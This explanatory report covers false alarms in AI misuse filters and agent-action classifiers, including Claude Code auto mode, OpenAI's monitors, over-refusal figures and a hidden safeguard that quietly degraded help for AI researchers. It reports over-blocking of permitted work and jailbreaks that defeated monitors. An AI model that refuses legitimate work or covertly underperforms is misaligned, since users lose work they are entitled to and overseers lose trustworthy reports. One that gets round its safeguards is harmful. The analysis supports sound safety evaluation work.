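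How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. It looks for destructive or unauthorised actions, such as deleting shared data, rather than specifically for malware. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. At that rate, a harmless session with 50 independent checks would have an 18% chance of being blocked at least once.

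Anthropic acknowledges that this would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session. Instead, the agent receives the reason for each block and usually finds another way. Auto mode stops the agent and brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action. This figure combines correct blocks with false alarms, so it can't show by itself that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks, although *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents it as evidence of that.

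### How a second check reduces false alarms

Many filters use a quick first check on everything and a slower second check on whatever the first one flags. If the first check flags 5% of harmless requests and the second wrongly upholds 2% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. Out of a million harmless requests, the first check would flag 50,000 and the second would block 1,000.

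The second check also wrongly clears some harmful requests that the first one flagged, and it can't recover any that the first one missed. If the first catches 99% of harmful requests and the second upholds 95% of those, together they catch about 94%.

The 2% error rate in this example has to be measured on harmless requests that the first check flagged. These are harder to judge than average, so a classifier that errs on 2% of all harmless requests will probably err on more than 2% of these. If both checks react to the word "exploit", the second could repeat nearly all of the first one's mistakes. To avoid this, the second check needs evidence that the first lacked, such as the rest of the file or the user's request, or it has to make better use of the same evidence.

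Auto mode shows that the second approach can work. Its two checks run the same model on the same material, but the first gives a yes or no at once, while the second reasons before it answers. The first check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second confirmed only about 1 in 20 of those false alarms, which cut the rate to 0.4%. But adding the second check raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a test on 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

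Anthropic also tested how much context to give the classifier. With only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Adding the user's messages corrected this. When the researchers also added the agent's explanations and tool results, the classifier performed worse on dangerous actions. They suspect that the longer text was harder to process and that the agent's explanations influenced the verdict. A second check therefore benefits from including the user's request, but adding more context can make it less accurate.

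*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another two-stage Anthropic filter, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. First, a probe reads the model's activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that reads the text. The system then combines both scores. In tests on attempts to get around the filter, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which the researchers see as a sign that the probe picks up different evidence. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic, fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that reached the second stage.

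### False alarms in antivirus tests

Antivirus products have false-positive rates far below 0.05% on ordinary software. Selinger (2026) reports a test of 14 home products by the laboratory AV-TEST in March and April 2026. The testers copied more than 1.5 million harmless applications to each computer, and 13 products flagged at most two of them. The exception, from EnigmaSoft, raised 15 alarms and blocked two applications. Selinger also reports a similar test of 16 business products on nearly 1.5 million files, in which several products flagged a single file and the rest flagged none.

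AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026) gives an industry average of two false detections in 1,223,746 files for May and June, or about 1 in 600,000. At that false-positive rate, if 1 file in 10,000 were malicious and a scanner caught 99% of the malicious files, more than 98% of its alarms would be correct.

Another laboratory found larger differences between products. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covers 20 products tested in March. Their false alarms ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda, with an average of 14. The report doesn't give the size of the clean set, so these counts can't be converted into rates. Products with more false alarms weren't necessarily better at stopping malware. Panda failed to stop 83 of 10,000 malicious samples, compared with 3 for Kaspersky.

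The detailed results also show that 15 of the 20 products flagged the same harmless program, Thinkgrinder, though several of them use the same engine. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) reports that some vendors defend a false alarm by pointing out that other vendors also flag the file.

These low rates probably don't carry over to AI output filters, because the rates depend partly on lists of known safe files, which don't include code a model has just written. AV-Comparatives warns that products can raise more false alarms when they are offline and can't consult such lists. The engines that Aghakhani and colleagues tested also did far worse on harmless files that the researchers had just packed. Readable source code should be easier to judge than packed files, so neither kind of test gives a good estimate of its false-alarm rate.

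### Published rates for AI filters

AI developers have published some error rates for their own filters, but they count different things.

| Filter | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons filter, January 2025 | Additional refusals in 5,000 conversations | 0.38% |
| Anthropic's weapons filter, December 2025 | Flags on all traffic, right or wrong | 0.05% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Harmless agent actions blocked | 0.4% |
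| Google's cyber misuse detectors | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.1–1.9% |
| Google's cyber misuse detectors | Harmless security questions flagged | 4.7–25.5% |
| Google's cyber misuse detectors | Extremely long coding prompts flagged | 0–82% |

The first figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and the second from Cunningham and colleagues. Neither filter looks for malicious code. The second figure includes correct flags, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05% and may be lower. The researchers measured the flags by running the filter on real traffic without blocking anything.

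The last three rows come from Kramár and colleagues, who compared 16 detectors. The security questions included requests to explain a historical breach and to check code for vulnerabilities. Every detector flagged these more often than ordinary coding prompts, usually at least ten times as often. The detector with the lowest false-positive rate on coding prompts, 0.1%, missed 9.7% of short attack prompts. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were harmful, about 1 in 12 of its alarms would be correct.

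The extremely long prompts contained whole code projects and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One detector raised no false alarms on them but missed 88% of attacks hidden in similar prompts. The detector that flagged 82% of the harmless prompts caught every attack. A false-positive rate is therefore of little use for judging a filter without its recall on the same kind of material.

Precision and recall don't reveal the false-positive rate either, unless the share of harmful items in the test is known. For example, OpenAI's published figures for its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor would imply a false-positive rate on prompts of about 7% if 5% of the test prompts were harmful, and about 33% if 20% were.

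### Test sets that are half malware

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. This makes precision look much higher than it would be in use, and it also inflates F1 scores, which depend partly on precision. It doesn't bias recall or the false-positive rate if the items in each group are typical.

MalTotal, the source-code detector of Zhao and colleagues, had a precision of 95.7% on Python in a test with nearly equal numbers of malicious and harmless projects. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be about 18% if 1 project in 100 were malicious. If 1 project in 10,000 were malicious, only about 1 alarm in 445 would be correct.

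In the researchers' scan of GitHub, between 0.5% and 0.9% of the projects were malicious, depending on whether self-described security research counts as malware. At those base rates, the error rates from the Python test would give a precision of about 10% to 17%. The actual precision was 36% to 68%, which is well below 95.7%, as expected from Bayes' rule. It was higher than calculated because MalTotal flagged less than 1% of the harmless projects on GitHub. The harmless projects in the test collection were apparently harder to judge, and the scan also covered other programming languages.

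A balanced test can mislead in two ways. It exaggerates the share of harmful items, which developers can correct with Bayes' rule if they know the real base rate. Its harmless items may also be easier or harder to classify than those in real traffic, and developers need a sample of that traffic to correct for the difference.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleadingly high on realistic data because harmful requests are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

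### How many coding requests are harmful

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and AI developers seldom publish the real one. Axelsson also had to guess how many intrusions his imaginary office would suffer. If 1 coding request in 100 were harmful, half the alarms from a filter with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% would be correct, compared with 1 in 100 at the assumed rate.

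Developers can't find the base rate by counting alarms, because the count includes false alarms and leaves out missed attacks. They can have people review a random sample of requests, but if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten harmful ones. If the reviewers recognised all ten but also misjudged 0.1% of the harmless requests, they would label about 110 requests harmful, and their estimate would be about 11 times the true rate.

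A flag rate can at least set an upper limit on how common harmful exchanges are. The weapons filter of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic. If it caught at least half of the harmful exchanges, no more than 0.1% of exchanges were harmful. The same reasoning would work for a filter on coding requests, but the limit depends on the assumption about what share of harmful exchanges the filter catches.

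The base rate also differs between groups of users. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, and caught 91.4% of short attack prompts. The table applies these rates to invented base rates and assumes the same recall for every group.

| Group | Harmful requests | False-positive rate | Correct alarms |
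|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programmers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 78 |
| Everyone who asks security questions | 1 in 100 | 6.7% | 1 in 8 |
| Vetted security professionals | 1 in 10,000 | 6.7% | 1 in 735 |

An alarm on a security question is more likely to be correct than one on an ordinary coding prompt, even though the filter makes almost ten times as many mistakes on harmless security questions. But if the person asking is a vetted professional, the alarm is almost certainly false. The filter can't identify a vetted professional from the question alone, which strengthens the case for identity checks. OpenAI requires them of people who frequently use high-risk cyber capabilities.

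### When low precision is acceptable

A filter that is usually wrong can still be worth using if a missed attack does enough harm. Let p be the precision. For every correct alarm, the filter raises (1 − p)/p false ones. Blocking is worthwhile on average only if

cost of a missed attack / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p) / p

In the invented case of 1 harmful request in 10,000, the break-even ratio is about 101 at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 5 at 0.05% and about 1 at 0.01%. If a false alarm takes ten minutes of a programmer's time, each correct alarm at the 1% rate has to prevent harm equal to about 17 hours of work for the filter to break even. Serious ransomware does far more damage than that, but a network scanner that intruders can easily get elsewhere probably does not.

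A threshold can be a bad choice even when its average number of false alarms per attack caught is acceptable. Suppose that 100 in every million requests are harmful, and that a strict setting catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, while a more sensitive one catches 99% with a rate of 1%. In a million requests, the sensitive setting catches 9 more attacks and raises about 9,500 more false alarms. That is about 1,055 false alarms for each additional attack, although the average for that setting is only 101. A developer who thinks a missed attack is 500 times as bad as a false alarm should choose the strict setting, even though both settings average fewer than 500 false alarms per attack caught.

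The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds. A block that makes an agent try another command does much less harm than one that ends its work, and sending the request to a less capable model may fall somewhere in between. The same precision can therefore be acceptable for one response and too low for another.

Kramár and colleagues are unusual in publishing the weights behind their thresholds. They gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. Because these weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a single missed attack can still count for far more than a single false alarm. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the weights would imply that one missed attack is about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 were an attack, they would imply that it is about as bad as 100.

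The researchers gave false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of only 2, because they consider an occasional mistake on them acceptable. They used this weight only to score the finished detectors. The data they used to set the thresholds contained no such questions, and its ordinary prompts had nothing to do with coding.

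## Deliberate over-blocking in deployed AI filters

AI developers sometimes block requests that they believe are harmless. Anthropic does this with a safety margin, which covers requests that have a small chance of being harmful, so its filter passes only requests that look clearly safe. The margin overlaps heavily with what Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and includes some work that the company considers benign. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

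When a filter blocks a harmless request, the false positive is deliberate if the developer knew that the threshold would stop such requests and accepted this. Accidental false positives come from mistakes, such as a shortcut feature or a badly worded instruction. Suppose a filter blocks everything that scores 0.5 or more, and its developer knows that requests to scan a public website for known flaws score about 0.6. Blocking those requests is deliberate if the developer accepts it. If a request to convert a text file also scores 0.6, that block is accidental, since nothing about the conversion suggests an attack.

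The two kinds of false alarm are hard to separate in practice, because a wide safety margin also turns more of a classifier's mistakes into blocks. At a threshold of 0.8, the file conversion would have passed despite its inflated score. Anthropic attributes likely false positives to the safety margin even when they affect benign work such as debugging. A developer that attributes every false alarm to the margin has less reason to look for the classifier's mistakes among them.

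### What a wider margin costs and prevents

Moving a threshold can reduce either missed attacks or false alarms, but reducing both takes a better classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for three successive models that illustrate the difference. The figures cover the models' own refusals in biology rather than a separate filter for code, but the trade-off is the same. The table converts OpenAI's scores into percentages.

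| Model | Severe requests handled unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% |

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, wrongful refusals fell sharply and unsafe answers rose slightly. From Sol to Astra, wrongful refusals rose and unsafe answers fell. Astra still did better than GPT-5.5 on both measures, so extra caution alone can't explain the improvement. SecureBio, an outside organisation, also compared Sol and Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from Sol's 66.2%, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

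A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Suppose harmful requests usually score about 0.9, and someone finds a wording that lowers the score of one kind of harmful request by 0.2. The reworded request scores 0.7, so it gets past a filter with a threshold of 0.8 but not one with a threshold of 0.5. The lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. A wording that lowered the score by 0.5 would get past both filters, so the margin helps only against jailbreaks that lower the score by a limited amount.

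Anthropic describes the same idea in terms of what a jailbreak unlocks. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 to be minor. A wide margin should produce this result, although Anthropic was assessing its own filter.

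### Anthropic's filters from April to November 2026

Complaints increased after Anthropic released Opus 4.7, the model that stopped during Eric's file conversion. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises an article in The Register, counts more than 30 reports from Claude Code users in April 2026. Users reported that Claude refused prompts in Russian, flagged teaching material for cybersecurity labs, and failed to recognise exemptions Anthropic had already approved when they used the model through its API. We can't calculate an error rate from these reports, because many people never report a block and the number of harmless requests is unknown. But they do suggest that some blocks were accidental, since no safety policy would single out Russian.

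On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a small group of trusted organisations could use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead.

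That figure includes correct blocks and covers subjects besides cybersecurity. It is also an average, so the rate may be much higher for some users, such as network administrators.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the weaker model answered. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal reply. The first result was probably an accident, because a school biology question seems too innocent to be caught even by a filter with a wide safety margin.

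Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models because Amazon's researchers had found a technique for making Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique, not attacks in general. Anthropic did not say how many false alarms the classifier added.

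By November, Anthropic had reduced the number of blocks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

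A fall in blocks doesn't measure the fall in false alarms, because the count includes both correct and mistaken blocks. For example, if the older filter made 1,000 cybersecurity blocks, 200 of them correct, and the newer one makes 400, the totals don't show how many of the 400 are mistaken.

| | Correct blocks | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Newer filter, no less effective | 200 | 200 | 400 |
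| Newer filter, merely less strict | 80 | 320 | 400 |

In the second row, false alarms fall by 75% and no additional attacks get through. In the third row, they fall by only 60% and the filter misses 120 attacks that the older one would have stopped. Anthropic states that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would put Fable 5.2 closer to the second row. The number of blocks isn't enough to confirm this. The comparison also depends on whether the two versions received similar requests.

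At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them. He announced that Anthropic was holding back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep pace with development.

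Anthropic accepted more false alarms in June to release a model sooner, but in November it chose to delay instead. It may have doubted that a wide margin would stop enough attacks on a stronger model, or thought that a wide enough margin would block too many harmless requests from ordinary users.

### OpenAI's monitor and account strikes

OpenAI built its two-stage monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could automate serious cyberattacks but couldn't rule it out, so it took precautions. OpenAI can block replies or send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and strikes against an account can lead to a warning, restricted access or a ban. Logged-in users needed to join Trusted Access only if they often did high-risk dual-use work. OpenAI called account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and expected the monitor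 to flag some important and valuable work.

Despite its low precision, the monitor was not hard to defeat. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and submitted 21. Six worked on all six test requests, and another 14 worked on at least four. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. With up to 200 attempts per request, that jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of the requests in a set that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had other safeguards and planned to fix the weaknesses.

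GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI kept the two-stage design and reports that the reasoning model in it performs about as well as the one used for GPT-5.5.

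It also uses probes, which it calls activation classifiers, in higher-risk cases. If a probe detects a suspicious pattern, the reply pauses while a second check examines it. If that check finds nothing harmful, the reply continues, so a false alarm from the probe causes only a short delay.

For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses most dual-use requests, including ones it would normally answer. This makes sense if attackers are more common among those accounts. But a false alarm can also contribute to an account's risk rating, so a programmer whose work the monitor has wrongly flagged may get more refusals.

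OpenAI made a similar choice, though it doesn't use the term "safety margin". Before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards would create more friction than the company ultimately intended. Extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### The Codex update of July 2026

Codex also has a check called auto-review, or Guardian, in which a model reviews some of the agent's actions before they run. It is separate from the misuse monitor and guards against harm by the agent itself. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it should block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations.

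*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a blog about Codex, reports that after an update on 9 July 2026 changed the instructions for this check, Auto-review began to treat an ordinary `git push` as data theft. This command uploads a programmer's latest changes to a shared copy of the project, often on another company's server. OpenAI restored the earlier instructions on 13 July. The Codex release notes that the post quotes confirm this and attribute it to "a prompting regression". They don't mention `git push`, so the blog is the only source for that detail.

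The reported error is plausible because a push does send private code to another computer. It differs from theft mainly in who controls the destination and whether the owner wants the code there. If the blog is right, these blocks were accidental. OpenAI withdrew the new instructions after four days, which it would have had little reason to do if it had intended the blocks.

### Why developers accept false alarms

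Developers argue that a single missed request could do far more damage than many wrongful blocks. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser while experts supervised but did not guide it. It broke into a test version after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. A criminal with the same help could attack a very large number of people before anyone fixed the flaws.

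Attackers have already used AI on a smaller scale. Oathout and colleagues describe a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

A wide margin may also be better for most users than the alternative, which could be no release at all. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the safeguards made it possible to offer Fable to everyone. A novelist or an accountant gets a stronger model and rarely notices the filter. Someone whose request triggers it still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so a false alarm is less disruptive than a refusal would be.

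This argument is convincing for requests close to the dangerous capability, such as writing exploits for unknown flaws. It is much weaker for debugging, where a mistaken block protects the public only if attackers could disguise dangerous requests as debugging and the filter couldn't tell them from real debugging.

### What defenders lose

For users, the main objection to over-blocking is that the people asking for security help are mostly defenders. Oathout and colleagues describe those who ask AI models for such help as overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders, though they give no figures. They contrast cybersecurity with other dangerous subjects, where most people who ask for the details shouldn't have them and refusing does little harm.

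In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra had to write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show whether attackers could really use a flaw. Defenders need these to decide which flaws to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard safeguards and 92% with the safeguards relaxed for verified defenders. Since the model can clearly do the work, nearly all of the difference comes from the safeguards.

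Attackers can choose a more permissive model. In the Scale AI test, run in September 2026, the most permissive of six models was free to download and gave usable help on 44% of the 1,849 prompts. The closed models from leading developers all stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. The prompts were written by people and covered eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for persuading a model to help. A language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

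These results show that attackers can get a lot of help elsewhere, sometimes from other closed models. But they measure only how willing the models were to help, and an answer can be specific enough to act on and still be much worse than what Mythos or Astra could provide. Each prompt was a single message, whereas Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents because attackers use them that way. Scale AI sells this kind of testing to AI developers, so it has a stake in the subject, though no obvious stake in this particular result.

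Fable 5's return in July supports the users' case better. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had found with Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that gives its lowest rating to those that add nothing to attackers' existing tools. The Amazon technique would probably get that rating or one close to it. The new classifier therefore gave ordinary programmers more false alarms and very little protection. It also helped restore their access to the model, because it was part of Anthropic's response to the government's order.

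False alarms can also weaken security. OpenAI acknowledges that they increase the volume of automated and human review and can delay the detection of malicious users.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard it is to get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic considers this in its rules on finding vulnerabilities, but its safety margin also blocks work that other models do freely.

### Retraining the classifier

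Retraining is the only remedy here that helps people who don't know why a filter blocked them. Fable 5.2 is the main evidence that it works for code. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that an updated classifier triggers on many fewer harmless requests than the launch version. Both results come from Anthropic, and neither includes the false-positive rate and recall on the same requests before and after retraining, which would settle the matter.

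Retraining can also make over-blocking worse, as it did for routine coding with the July classifier. Developers can check for this by testing pairs of similar requests. Oathout and colleagues write each topic in four versions and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases. They count a refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Such a test would have a good chance of catching a filter that blocks an ordinary `git push`, if that command were among the test requests.

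### Verifying who is asking

Both companies relax their safeguards for people who prove who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer |
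| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | None |

OpenAI has renamed its Trusted Access programme Daybreak and divided it into two levels, Blue and Red. According to the system card, Blue improved Astra's exploit writing and raised its completion rate for red-teaming tasks, in which defenders imitate attackers, from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Blue, Astra still completed only 3.5% of a set of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, which OpenAI presents as a sign that Blue doesn't unlock everything.

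Those gains aren't yet available to everyone with Blue access. OpenAI says on its Daybreak help page that Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users and refuses less only for those with Red access. Blue users can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI is working on extending this to Astra.

Verification also excludes some honest people. A freelance penetration tester can't get Anthropic's Red Team level as an individual. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Firms need separate approval to work for clients. Individual Daybreak users need a physical security key, and the programme isn't available in every region. OpenAI once removed some Blue users' access because of a fault in its verification process, then apologised and told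 them to apply again.

Both companies warn that filters may still block verified users' permitted work. OpenAI also lists a malicious person gaining trusted access as one of its remaining risks. The completion rates show how much work verification makes possible, but not how many impostors get through or how many honest applicants fail verification.

Verification is mostly irrelevant to ordinary programmers. Anthropic tells users that they don't need it for everyday secure development. Someone whose file conversion triggers the filter has no security work to describe in an application and needs a more accurate filter instead.

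### Explaining blocks and hearing appeals

Explaining a block would help users work around it if it was accidental, or stop repeating the request if the policy forbids it, but developers worry that it would also help attackers. OpenAI told four outside testing organisations which stage of its safeguards had blocked each attempt, and found that this let them search for weaknesses far more systematically than ordinary access would have. The testers still found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

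When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it tried hiding one set of safeguards from users. The model gave less effective help with developing advanced language models, without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic also said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and expected very few false positives.

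After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these safeguards visible. It also promised that its API would return a reason for each flagged request.

If Anthropic is right, visible filters need wider margins and raise more false alarms than hidden ones. But users can't report a false alarm they never notice, so a developer can easily underestimate how many a hidden filter causes. The developer can also tell users about a block without giving full details. Naming the general category, such as "malware" or "data theft", reveals little to an attacker, who already knows what they requested. Naming the file that triggered the alarm would help programmers much more, but it would also show attackers what to change.

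Evidence on appeals is scarce. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes building an export feature that let users and administrators of his own company's software move account records between internal systems. Codex wrote the code without objection, but about a day later he received an automated warning for cyber abuse.

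His appeal failed, and the reply didn't identify the prompt, the rule or what he should avoid in future. A later forum response, apparently from OpenAI, called the suggestion to provide clearer information useful feedback but gave no timeline for doing so. This is one person's account, and outsiders can't check what else the monitor processed.

Appeals also take too long to help users with work in progress. They could still improve a filter, because each successful appeal gives the developer a harmless example that its classifier misjudged. That works only if users think it is worth appealing and reviewers assess each case afresh.

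### Reviewing accounts afterwards

A developer can also let a doubtful request through and review the account later. This doesn't interrupt honest users, and it can reveal patterns that a check on a single message misses. OpenAI warns that an attacker can combine individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions and accounts, into a harmful operation. A filter that checks each step separately might pass them all, or might have to block a lot of harmless work to stop them.

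Later review also has drawbacks. It usually requires the company to keep users' data, which many businesses don't want. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its verification programme, with limited exceptions. Later review also still produces false alarms, such as the warning that the programmer with the export feature received a day after he had finished.

The most serious limitation of a review is that it can't undo an attack that has already succeeded. Reviews are therefore much better suited to scans of public systems and other low-risk work in the safety margin than to requests for new exploits.
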